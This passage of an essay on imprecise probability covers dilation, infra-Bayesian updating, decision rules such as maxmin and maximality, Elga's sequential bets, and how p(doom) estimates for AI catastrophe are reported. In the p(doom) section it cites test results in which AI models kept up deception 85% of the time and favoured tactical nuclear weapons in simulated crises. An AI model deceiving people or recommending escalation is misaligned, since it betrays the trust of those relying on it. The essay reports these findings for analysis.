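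The rule can also remove dilation. For the two coins, we put a mass of 1/2 on each face of X and leave Y open. After we learn that the coins match, heads on X still has a probability of exactly 1/2, which is the answer White wants. But these masses allow Y to depend on X, and the rule favours the case in which Y always copies X. This answer therefore comes from leaving out our assumption that the coins are independent.

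### When the best plan changes

Dilation can also make people abandon good plans. Suppose someone has £45 and can spend it on a ticket that pays £100 if X lands heads. Before they learn whether X and Y match, the ticket's expected value is exactly £50, so the best plan is to buy it whatever they learn.

Suppose this person always picks the option with the highest lower expectation, a rule called maxmin. If they hear that the coins match, the ticket's lower expectation is zero, because Y might always land tails, so they keep the £45. They would also keep it if they heard that the coins differ, because Y might always land heads. Before the message, they would therefore pay up to £5 not to hear it.

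This is *dynamic inconsistency*: a plan that was best in advance looks worse after conditioning, even though nothing unexpected has happened. This happens because the worst case differs between branches. A coin Y that always lands tails is worst after a match and best after a mismatch, so no single value of q is bad for the whole plan. Someone with a single probability measure avoids this because the same measure applies in both branches.

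One solution is to choose a complete plan at the start and never reconsider it, but this requires deciding in advance how to respond to every possible message.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* to combine sets of probabilities with a consistent way to update them. Their main concern was a learner whose hypotheses don't include the true environment. The convergence results for precise Bayesians assume that nobody has ruled out the truth. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explains that this assumption fails in the real world because a learner has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the learner. But the world contains the learner, and may contain others just as complex.

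Kosoy lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Suppose a learner observes an endless sequence of zeros and ones. One hypothesis might be that every second digit is zero, leaving the others unspecified. This hypothesis is a credal set containing every measure that makes those digits zero. Any single measure, even an average over the set, would also make predictions about the remaining digits, which may be too complex for the learner to predict. The learner can give ordinary prior probabilities to such hypotheses and still assume the worst within each one.

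An *infradistribution* adds two numbers to each measure in a credal set. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write each element as (λμ, b), where μ is a probability measure, λ is a weight and b is an offset. A payoff f gets the score

λμ(f) + b,

where μ(f) is its expected value under μ. The infradistribution's value for f is the lowest of these scores. An ordinary credal set has λ = 1 and b = 0 throughout.

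When the learner observes E, the update has three steps:

1. Restrict each measure to the outcomes in E, without rescaling it.
2. Add to b the expected payoff that the plan would have earned in the branches where E didn't happen.
3. Shift and rescale all the scores together, so that a payoff of 0 has value 0 and a payoff of 1 has value 1.

In the ticket example, the plan was to buy in both branches. After a match, the offset is therefore what buying would have earned if the coins had differed, or 50(1 − q) pounds. Before the third step, the scores are as follows.

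| Chance of heads on Y | Offset | Buy the ticket | Keep the £45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £50 | £0 + £50 = £50 | £22.50 + £50 = £72.50 |
| 1/2 | £25 | £25 + £25 = £50 | £22.50 + £25 = £47.50 |
| 1 | £0 | £50 + £0 = £50 | £22.50 + £0 = £22.50 |
| Lowest score | | £50 | £22.50 |

Buying is still better, as it was in advance. The third step changes all the scores in the same way, so it doesn't affect the ranking. With only one measure, the offset is the same for every option and the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

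The drawback is that belief is no longer separate from value. The offset depends on the payoffs and on the plan for branches that didn't happen, so two people with the same information but different stakes have to update differently.

### What infra-Bayesian learners can learn

Most of the results concern *bandits*, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options called arms and observes an outcome each time. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set. In every round, an adversary can pick any measure from the chosen arm's set, and the outcome is drawn from that measure.

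In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets its traffic lights each day. The average number of trips on one road is constant, and so is the average number of trips to the beach and the cinema combined. The split between those two destinations can change with the weather, the films or the lights themselves. The learner can discover the two averages and prepare for the worst split without predicting the actual one.

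The measure of success is *regret*. If V is the best worst-case reward per round that someone could guarantee if they knew the true credal sets, regret over N rounds is

N × V − the learner's expected total reward.

For hypotheses with a suitable linear structure, Kosoy proves that regret over N rounds grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per round is therefore about ten times smaller with 100 times as many rounds. If the best arm is better than the rest by a clear margin, regret can grow only logarithmically.

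This standard is weaker than the usual one for adversarial problems, which compares the learner with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, defend it by noting that in some multi-step problems, regret against the best choice in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps. They extend the theory to such problems and characterise which classes of hypotheses allow regret to grow like N raised to a power below 1. If several hypotheses are true at once, a learner with low regret does at least about as well as the most favourable of them guarantees. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

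*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a special case in which the arms and outcomes each form a ball, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis sets linear constraints on the average outcome. Regret again grows like √N, apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on √N because the problem includes an ordinary bandit problem with that limit. The paper also proves that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient algorithm.

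*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) applies similar ideas to prediction by letting both the hypotheses and the learner name several possible labels for each case. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the lowest limit a learner can guarantee on its mistakes over N cases is constant, proportional to √N or equal to N.

All these guarantees hold only if at least one of the learner's hypotheses is true. This condition is much easier to meet when a hypothesis can be a constraint as modest as "these two averages are constant".

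Aryal and colleagues tested small infra-Bayesian learners in simulations. In one, the arm that gave rewards more often could also carry a small risk of losing 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds had this trap, a Bayesian learner that gave the trap a prior probability of only 1% had a catastrophe rate of 65%. The infra-Bayesian learner had a rate of 4%, the same as a Bayesian learner with the correct prior. When only 1% of worlds had the trap, the infra-Bayesian learner did worse because of its caution, with a median regret of 39.6 against 0.4 for the Bayesian learner. The first comparison uses a deliberately wrong prior, so it shows how well the infra-Bayesian learner protects against a bad prior, not how often people have one.

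Infra-Bayesian learners also keep some belief inertia by design. In another simulation, the first arm's chance of paying out was between 0.3 and 0.7, the second's was between 0.4 and 0.8, and both could change every round. The learner always chose the second arm, and would have done so however often the first paid out. This is sensible if an adversary sets the chances, but wasteful if they are fixed. For the hundred cards, where k is fixed, a learner should therefore treat each value of k as a separate hypothesis.

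### Evidence about missing answers

How evidence changes the undefined mass depends on whether we could have received the same evidence if there were no answer. Learning that the card has a colour rules out the colourless cards, so the undefined mass falls from 0.10 to zero. If we learn only that the card isn't blue, and a colourless card counts as "not blue", the colourless cards are still possible. They are then 10 of the 50 + k remaining cards, so the undefined mass rises to between 0.14 and 0.20.

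Rescaling too soon can prevent us from learning from new evidence, as the random counter from earlier shows. Its program has a probability of 1/2 of never stopping. If it is still running after one step, that probability rises to 0.50/0.67 = 0.75, and after five steps it is about 0.89. But someone who had removed the undefined mass at the start and rescaled the rest would give "never stops" a probability of zero, and conditioning could never raise it, however long the program ran.

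Rescaling each measure separately also loses information about how well each one predicted the evidence. After we learn that the card isn't blue, the measure with k = 20 has a total weight of 0.70 and the one with k = 0 has 0.50. If we rescale both totals to 1, we can no longer tell that the first measure predicted better, so we can't discard bad predictors or weight hypotheses correctly. The infra-Bayesian update rescales all its measures by the same factor, which preserves the ratios between their total weights.

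Contradictions and crashes should be represented differently. In infra-Bayesianism, an empty set of measures represents something impossible, and its worst-case value is infinite because there are no measures to minimize over. Kosoy uses this for environments that predict the learner's actions. The hypothesis allows any prediction but assigns the empty set to whatever follows a false one, so a learner that plans for the worst acts as if the predictions will be true. If an engineer represented a crash in the same way, the learner would treat crashing as infinitely good. A possible crash should instead stay in the model as the outcome ⊥, with a payoff low enough to reflect its consequences.

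## Choosing when expected value is not a single number

Updating often leaves an option with a range of expected values, and the ranges for different options can overlap. Daniel Ellsberg's urn example shows how many people choose in such cases and why no single probability measure fits their choices.

### Ellsberg's urn

The urn described earlier holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person chooses one bet from each of two pairs before a marble is drawn at random.

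| | Red | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair: "red" | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| First pair: "blue" | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Second pair: "red or yellow" | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Second pair: "blue or yellow" | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People most often choose "red" and then "blue or yellow". Suppose someone who chooses this way has a probability measure p and wants the best chance of winning. Choosing "red" means p(red) is greater than p(blue). Choosing "blue or yellow" means p(blue) + p(yellow) is greater than p(red) + p(yellow), so p(blue) is greater than p(red). No measure fits both choices. An ordinary dislike of risk can't explain them either, because every bet pays $100 or nothing.

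The choices violate the *sure-thing principle* from Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice. Within each pair, the two bets pay the same if the marble is yellow, so changing that shared payoff from $0 to $100 shouldn't change which bet is better. Lower probabilities explain the choices, because someone who wants the best guaranteed chance of winning would prefer red (1/3) to blue (0), and "blue or yellow" (2/3) to "red or yellow" (1/3).

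Ellsberg tried problems like this on leading theorists. Paul Samuelson kept to Savage's rules, but Savage himself broke them and stood by his choices. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes such violations as deliberate and orderly, and argues that people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates.

The pattern is common but far from universal. *What I Disbelieve* (2026) cites a review of 40 experiments in which slightly more than half of the subjects avoided the bets with unknown odds. In its own study, which asked people to rate how strongly they disbelieved each outcome, only 6.4% avoided them. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) tested Savage's full set of axioms and found that people's choices were as consistent with expected utility when the probabilities were unknown as when they were known,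 with large differences between individuals. How people choose therefore depends on the person and the set-up, and these figures cannot show whether the common pattern is a mistake.

### Five rules

We can measure value in money when the sums are small. As before, L is an option's lowest expected value under any measure in the credal set, and U is its highest.

- *Maxmin expected utility* picks the option with the highest L. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for it in 1989.
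- The *Hurwicz rule*, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, picks the option with the highest αU + (1 − α)L. The number α runs from 0, which gives maxmin, to 1, which looks only at the best case.
- *Interval dominance* rules out an option if some rival's L is higher than the option's U.
- *Maximality*, which Walley favoured, rules out an option if some single rival has a higher expected value under every measure.
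- *E-admissibility*, which Levi favoured, keeps an option only if it is best under at least one measure.

Suppose someone can choose between a ticket that pays £1 if a card drawn from the hundred is red, a ticket that pays £1 if the card is blue, and a sure sum. If k of the 20 uncounted cards are red, the red ticket has an expected value of 40 + k pence and the blue ticket has an expected value of 50 − k pence.

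| Rule | Sure sum of 52p | Sure sum of 44p |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | sure sum | sure sum |
| Hurwicz with α = 0.75 | red | red |
| Interval dominance | red or sure sum | any of the three |
| Maximality | red or sure sum | any of the three |
| E-admissibility | red or sure sum | red or blue |

At 52p, every rule rejects the blue ticket because it is worth at most 50p in any pack that fits the description. Anyone who accepts the description should therefore turn it down, however bold or cautious they are. The red ticket is worth more than 52p if k is above 12 and less if k is below 12. Maximality allows either the red ticket or the sure sum because the evidence doesn't show which is better. Maxmin does choose between them, but the choice comes from caution rather than any new information about the cards. Under the Hurwicz rule, the person buys the red ticket if α is above 0.6.

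The rules give different results for a sure sum of 44p. Maxmin selects it because it has the best worst case. Maximality permits it because neither ticket beats it for every k. It is not E-admissible, because under every measure in the credal set the two tickets' values add up to 90p, so at least one ticket is worth 45p or more and beats the sure sum.

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives an argument for following E-admissibility in such cases. Suppose the person tosses a fair coin and takes the red ticket on heads and the blue one on tails. This plan has an expected value of 45p for every k, so it is better than the sure 44p under every measure. If we count the plan as an option, maximality also rules out the sure sum, and maxmin picks the plan. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms include a preference for hedges of this kind.

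The argument works only if the pack is independent of the coin toss. An opponent who could fix the pack after seeing the toss would make the red ticket worth 40p and the blue one worth 30p, an average of only 35p. The person must also stick to the plan. Once the coin lands heads, a maxmin chooser would prefer the 44p to the red ticket, which is another case of dynamic inconsistency. So the objection to taking the sure sum is strong for someone who can commit to a random choice but weaker otherwise.

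Interval dominance keeps too many options because it ignores how two options depend on the same unknown. Suppose a rival red ticket pays £1.02 on red but costs 5p on any other card. Its value ranges from 37.8p to 59.2p, which overlaps with the ordinary ticket's 40p to 60p, so interval dominance keeps both. Maximality rejects the rival because the ordinary ticket is better by at least 0.8p whatever k is. Interval dominance is still useful as a first filter. Troffaes proves that it never removes an option that maximality or E-admissibility would keep, and with 100 options it needs only 200 bounds, while comparing every pair for maximality needs 9,900.

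These last three rules allow fewer options as the credal set shrinks. Maxmin usually selects a single option even when the person is completely ignorant, so a single selection doesn't show that the person knows much.

### When an option may have no outcome

The tickets so far pay nothing on a colourless card, so every draw has a payoff. Suppose instead that a colourless card means the bet is never resolved. The 0.10 probability of "no answer" doesn't determine how bad that outcome is. If the holder values an unresolved bet at v pence, the red ticket is worth 40 + k + v/10 and the blue one is worth 50 − k + v/10.

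The value v does not affect the comparison between red and blue, but it does affect how each compares with the sure sum. With 52p on offer, maximality rules out the red ticket if v is below −80, because the ticket is then worth less than 52p even if k = 20. With 44p on offer, the sure sum becomes E-admissible if v is −10 or lower. Looking at the 20 uncounted cards would reveal k but not v. Someone unsure about v can try a range of values and rule out only the options that lose for all of them.

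It is also risky to compare options using only the cases each one answers. The navigation program described earlier found a good route in 89 of 100 tests, or 98.9% of the 90 it answered. Suppose a rival answers all 100 and finds a good route in 93. Its success rate is lower, at 93%, but it finds more good routes, so it is the better program if no answer is as bad as a wrong one.

Contradictory judgements cause a different failure because they leave the credal set empty. Maxmin would then rate every option as infinitely good, for the same reason as in infra-Bayesianism. Maximality would rule out every option because, with no measures in the set, each option trivially counts as better than the others under all measures. E-admissibility would also rule out every option, since it keeps only those that are best under at least one measure. The person has to repair the judgements before using any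 of these rules.

### Elga's two bets

Rules that leave several options open are harder to defend when choices come one after another. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that nobody has explained how a perfectly rational person with a range of probabilities should act. Elga grants that some evidence seems too unspecific for an exact number, as when a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and we have to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste.

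Let H be any claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Someone offers a person Bet A and then, as soon as the person answers, Bet B.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

The person knows in advance that both bets will be offered, cares only about money, and learns nothing about H between the offers. Someone with an exact probability for H accepts Bet A if that probability is below 0.6 and Bet B if it is above 0.4, so they always take at least one. Now suppose the probability ranges from 0.10 to 0.80. The expected value of Bet A then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to $10. If the person considers each bet separately, maximality and E-admissibility allow them to refuse both. They may therefore end up with nothing when taking both bets would have guaranteed them $5, which Elga finds plainly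 irrational.

Elga considers several solutions. One is to bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, 0.45. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45, but anyone who objects to an exact probability should object to an exact price too. Another is to let each choice narrow the range, so that refusing Bet A leaves only probabilities from 0.60 to 0.80. Someone who put on a raincoat would then have to become more confident of rain, even though putting on a raincoat isn't evidence that it will rain.

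### Planning ahead, whole sequences and accepting the cost

A more promising reply is to choose a whole plan at the start. Taking both bets beats taking neither by $5 under every measure, so maximality rules out refusing both. It keeps the other three plans because each is best for some probabilities of H. Taking only Bet A is best below 0.4, taking only Bet B is best above 0.6, and taking both is best in between.

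The difficulty is following the plan through. Elga imagines Sally, who has refused Bet A and now has to decide about Bet B. A second Sally, who never heard of Bet A, has the same beliefs and faces the same possible gains and losses, and neither cares about anything else. If the second Sally may refuse Bet B, it is hard to see why the first may not. Elga raises the same objection to the view that a sequence of actions can be irrational even when each action in it is permissible.

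However, this objection also weakens the charge of irrationality. Once Sally has refused Bet A, she can no longer guarantee herself $5. She can only choose between nothing and a bet that may lose $10, so refusing the second bet doesn't give up a sure gain. Only someone who can decide on both bets together can guarantee the $5, and the rule for whole plans already forbids that person from refusing both.

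In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. They are willing to permit refusing both bets. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, they also point out that the same argument would show that no two goods are ever incomparable. For example, someone who can't rank a holiday in Rome against one in Oslo might swap Rome plus £50 for Oslo, then Oslo for Rome without the £50. Each swap seems permissible, but the person ends up £50 worse off. Few people would conclude from this that everyone must be able to rank all holidays exactly.

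A maxmin chooser who looks ahead avoids the problem in Elga's example entirely. If they accept Bet A, they will also take Bet B, because a sure $5 is better than a worst case of −$5. If they refuse Bet A, they will also refuse Bet B and get nothing. They foresee this, so they accept Bet A. Elga (2012) concedes the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, but adds that a maxmin chooser will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information, as in the earlier example of the two coins. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, likewise argues that Elga hasn't shown that every promising rule for imprecise probabilities fails.

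People who use ranges of probabilities therefore have to accept lost opportunities, plans they may later have no reason to keep, or an occasional wish not to know something. A single probability measure avoids all three, but it requires a number that the evidence may not support. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* notes that the two approaches generally lead to the same behaviour in the long run, when more evidence of the same kind hardly matters. The choice between them matters most when such evidence is scarce.

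### Acting for the long-run good

The far future is an extreme case. Anthony DiGiovanni writes for people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant in time. DiGiovanni argues that they usually have no reason, on those grounds, to prefer one strategy to another. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The value of a strategy depends on its consequences across the whole future, many of which nobody has thought of. Even the possibilities people have thought of, such as "misaligned AI takes over", each cover a huge variety of outcomes.
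2. There are many reasonable ways to fill in the details and weigh them up, and nothing favours one of these ways over the rest.
3. We should therefore represent a strategy's value by the whole set of expected values, and call it better than another only if it is better under every measure.
4. For nearly any two strategies, some reasonable measures favour the first and others favour the second, so the two are incomparable.

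DiGiovanni illustrates this with work on AI control, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems even if they are misaligned. The numbers below are guesses, and higher numbers are better.

| Future | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI settles space | −0.020 | 0.7 |
| Well-meaning people settle space | +0.010 | 2.0 |
| Malevolent people settle space | +0.001 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 |

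Multiplying each change by its value and adding the results gives +0.0058, so the work does good on balance. If the future with well-meaning people is worth only 0.2, the total becomes −0.0122. DiGiovanni thinks both values are reasonable and that averaging them would be arbitrary. The example depends on how wide the ranges are, so someone who thinks a future run by well-meaning people must be much better than one run by misaligned AI can reject the second calculation.

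Incomparable options differ from equally good ones, where any small advantage would break the tie. Suppose someone can't say whether pausing AI development would lower the risk of catastrophe, and then learns that an open letter supporting a pause has grown from 34,000 signatures to 40,000. DiGiovanni thinks this small piece of evidence can make a pause look better than before without making it better than the alternative. People may then choose on other grounds, such as a duty to stop serious present harm.

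A post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses Elga's argument to dismiss DiGiovanni's. But Elga explicitly allows that the same evidence may permit several exact probability measures. Two perfectly rational people could then hold exact and opposite views about a pause, and a third person couldn't use Elga's argument to choose between them.

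### The case for a best guess

Critics reply that unawareness affects every decision. People eat sandwiches without suspending judgement, even though nobody has listed all the ways that eating one might go wrong. DiGiovanni answers that we understand how sandwiches affect the body, that we have eaten many safely, and that every reasonable way of filling in the details gives the same verdict. The critics object that we can't measure what our models leave out, so we can't know that they leave out less about sandwiches than about the far future. This objection shows that we can't avoid trusting past experience to some extent. But we have plenty of experience with eating sandwiches and none of seeing how an attempt to improve the far future turned out.

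A second argument is that people can have good reasons that they can't state. Mathematicians often judge correctly that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it. A person's best guess may also contain information that would be lost if they reported only a wide range. This is a good reason to take experts' hunches seriously in fields where later results have confirmed earlier hunches, as proofs have in mathematics.

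The critics also argue that unknown considerations cancel out in expectation. Suppose two piles of heavy objects are hidden, and we have some weak reasons to think the left pile is heavier and others to think the right one is. If we learn that someone has added a pebble to the left pile, a defender of best guesses would bet on the left. DiGiovanni replies that the earlier reasons point in different directions without being exactly balanced, so the pebble can't break a tie.

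Both sides are partly right. Suppose the expected difference in weight is anywhere between 5 kg in favour of the right pile and 5 kg in favour of the left, and a 10-gram pebble shifts that range by 10 grams towards the left. Under every measure, a bet on the left is now better than it was, but it is better than a bet on the right under only some of them. Someone who has to bet and has no other reason to choose may as well bet on the left, but the pebble isn't a good reason to give up something valuable in order to do so.

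### Weighting and grading

Other critics accept ranges but think maximality ignores useful information. Suppose an action's effect, compared with doing nothing, is between a loss of 1 and a gain of 100. Under maximality, the action is incomparable with doing nothing, however large the possible gain. Yet if new evidence moves the lower end from just below zero to just above it, the action becomes strictly better.

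One proposal grades the comparison instead. For a range that includes zero, the degree to which the action is better than doing nothing is

D = (U + L)/(U − L),

which is 99/101, or about 0.98, for a range from −1 to 100. D rises smoothly to 1 as the lower end approaches zero. If the action brings a definite benefit of 1 now and has later effects anywhere from −10 to 10, its range is −9 to 11 and D is 0.1. Uncertainty about the later effects weakens the case for the action without erasing it.

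A natural extension ranks any two options by the midpoints of their ranges of expected value, which is the Hurwicz rule with α = 1/2. But consequences that are the same whichever option we choose can then reverse the ranking. Suppose a set of measures has four corners, and a background event changes every option's expected value by −1, −1, 1 and 1 at those corners.

| Option | Expected values at the four corners | Midpoint of range |
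|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −1 |
| A with the background event | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −1 |
| B with the background event | −1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |

A has the higher midpoint without the background event and B has the higher midpoint with it, although nobody's choice affects the event. Maxmin also reverses, because the lowest values for A and B are −1 and −2 without the event, and −2 and −1 with it. Maximality doesn't reverse, because it depends only on the difference between the options under each measure. Defenders of grading reply that a sensible comparison may depend on total outcomes, and that maximality's sudden jumps are worse. DiGiovanni doubts that we can even tell which end of such a range is further from zero.

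Judging a range of expected values by its ends also ignores how well supported each probability measure is. Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung give every measure a weight from 0 to 1, with at least one measure weighted 1. Under each measure, an option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option. They multiply this regret by the measure's weight and choose the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest.

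In the card example with a sure 44p, equal weights favour the red ticket because its largest regret is 10p, while the largest regret for the sure sum is 16p, which occurs if all 20 uncounted cards are red. If we had reason to give a weight of 0.1 to each k above 10, the largest weighted regret would still be 10p for red but would fall to 6p for the sure sum. The weights don't have to add up to 1, so using them commits a person to less than assigning probabilities to the measures would. They do need a basis, such as how well each measure has predicted past evidence, and this is mostly missing for effects in the far future.

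### The track record of precise forecasts

The best practical evidence for using exact probabilities comes from *superforecasters*, the most accurate participants in forecasting tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others. They give precise probabilities for political and economic events that have no obvious symmetry or stable frequency, and they do much better than chance. In a 2018 study of 888,328 geopolitical forecasts, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues found that rounding the probabilities to match a few common phrases, such as "likely", made the forecasts less accurate.

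A number that feels arbitrary can still contain information, and replacing every such forecast with a very wide range would lose it. This is a serious problem for anyone who suspends judgement as soon as a question becomes complicated. But the evidence doesn't show that every digit helps, or that exact forecasts beat carefully chosen ranges.

DiGiovanni objects that we have no direct evidence of anyone's accuracy about the far future, so it is uncertain how far forecasting skill carries over. The critics answer that the same is true of any new question. Nobody had evidence in 2025 of how well forecasters would predict the events of 2027, yet it was reasonable to expect some skill. They think predictability declines gradually from dice to elections to the distant future, with no point at which forecasting becomes impossible.

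Even if forecasters have some skill, they may not be accurate enough to tell which option is better. Suppose a policy might prevent a disaster or cause an equally bad one, and a forecaster's probabilities are usually within two percentage points of the best estimate anyone could make. If the forecaster puts the chance of preventing a disaster at 10% and the chance of causing one at 4%, the policy is probably worth having. If the figures are 0.5% and 0.4%, a forecaster with the same skill can't tell whether the policy does more good than harm. A long record of forecasts on similar questions would show whether the forecaster's errors are small enough to trust that difference, but no such record exists for the far future.

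## Reporting the risk of an AI catastrophe

People who work on AI safety often ask each other for their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI destroying humanity, usually by 2100. Estimates range from well under 1% to over 90%. No catastrophe of this kind has happened, so nobody can check these forecasts against past cases. The estimates also differ partly because people are answering different questions.

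### Sorting the question

Researchers have measured frequencies for only a few parts of "the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100". *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites tests in which AI models kept up a deception 85% of the time, and simulated nuclear crises in which models favoured using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of runs. These figures describe particular models in particular tests, and don't show how a real crisis would develop or how far leaders would follow an AI's advice.

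Most of the question concerns disputed mechanisms, which are open alternatives without agreed weights. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger. Both groups expected AI to outperform people in nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

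The rest of the question may have no definite answer, because the event is not clearly defined. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel about catastrophes that AI directly causes. Some forecasters thought AI was becoming so involved in every kind of disaster that it was hard to imagine one without it, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. If leaders start a nuclear war after following an AI's advice, two people who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether AI caused it.

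"Permanent human disempowerment" is even less clear. Respondents to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) disagreed about whether it includes a future in which humanity deliberately hands control to successors who share its values. When a phrase has a few reasonable meanings, we can leave the choice between them open and give a probability under each. But if a forecaster has no particular meaning in mind, their probability doesn't describe any event.

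### What the published figures measure

Even "extinction" can have a technical meaning. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2022 forecasting tournament counted any fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that domain experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

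| Forecast | Event by 2100 | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | AI reduces the population to below 5,000 | 3% (domain experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023 | AI causes extinction, or a collapse that lasts a million years | 25% (concerned group), 0.10% (sceptics) |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 25% |
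| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

The 59 leaders gave answers from 5% to 95%. They were attending a meeting about existential risk, so the sample leans towards people who already take the danger seriously, as the survey's organisers acknowledge.

Lohn starts from the widest gap in the table, between 25% and 0.10%, a factor of 250. These were the median forecasts of two groups of 11 people before eight weeks of reading and debate. Afterwards, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, a factor of about 170. The event they forecast was either extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for a million years, though Lohn at one point describes the figures as forecasts of extinction.

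The organisers chose the two groups because the groups disagreed with each other. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and other people in the effective altruism movement suggested the concerned participants. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The factor of 250 therefore shows how far apart the two selected groups were, not how widely experts in general disagree.

The gap between the two groups' forecasts narrowed far more when the question changed than when the groups debated. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability that more than 60% of people would die within some five-year period before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%. When they asked about the next thousand years, and counted large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction, the medians were 40% and 30%. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon things could go wrong and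 how badly.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

Lohn thinks a single probability also hides the difference between having evidence against a catastrophe and having little evidence at all. The brief gives the example of a six-sided die. We have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. Rolling a star has a belief of 1/6, because one face certainly has a star, and a plausibility of 4/6, because the three unseen faces might all have stars too.

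For AI, Lohn proposes asking experts for three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief in a catastrophe is C and its plausibility is C + I. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn converts a triplet into a probability with the formula

p = C/(C + N),

which gives 1/3 for the die, the share of stars among the faces we have seen.

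Very different triplets can give the same probability. Both [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] give 0.25, but an expert who reports the first claims to know everything relevant, while an expert who reports the second claims to know almost nothing. Different probabilities can also come from the same belief. For example, the two groups in the forecasting study could both have had a belief of 0.0005 in a catastrophe.

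| Group | Triplet | C/(C + N) | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| Concerned | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.25 | 0.9985 |

On this reading, the groups agree about the evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against one. If we treat belief and plausibility as bounds, each group's range contains the other group's probability, so neither group could call the other's probability wrong.

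Nobody asked the participants for triplets, so this is only a mathematical possibility. Lohn thinks their arguments suggest that they differed in belief too. The concerned group cited cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly.

### Testing the formula

The formula C/(C + N) ignores I. Using it means assuming that the unseen faces of the die have the same share of stars as the seen ones, much as a survey researcher might assume that people who didn't reply resemble those who did. The formula fails badly when there is evidence on only one side. The triplet [0.0001, 0, 0.9999] describes someone with almost no evidence, yet the formula gives a catastrophe a probability of 1. Adding the same tiny amount of evidence against a catastrophe would cut the probability to 1/2.

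In one of Lohn's examples, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Lohn says that the probability of guilt is higher than 80% but that nothing determines how much higher. But the formula gives a 100% probability of guilt for the witness's triplet, [0.8, 0, 0.2]. With no evidence at all, the formula is undefined because it divides zero by zero.

In a footnote, Lohn says that ignorance works like a 50/50 prior. But splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes gives a different formula, C + I/2, which raises the sceptics' probability from 0.001 to about 0.25 and the concerned group's from 0.25 to about 0.50. The contrast between a shared belief and a 250-fold difference in probability therefore depends on a formula that is reliable only when there is little ignorance. The triplets are still useful because they show what a single number leaves out.

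Forecasts of AI risk also need a fourth entry, for "no definite answer", if some futures fit neither "catastrophe" nor "no catastrophe". A triplet has no correct place for such futures. With the hundred cards, it would have to count the colourless ones either as ignorance or as evidence for blue, and both would be wrong.

### Two experts and six answers

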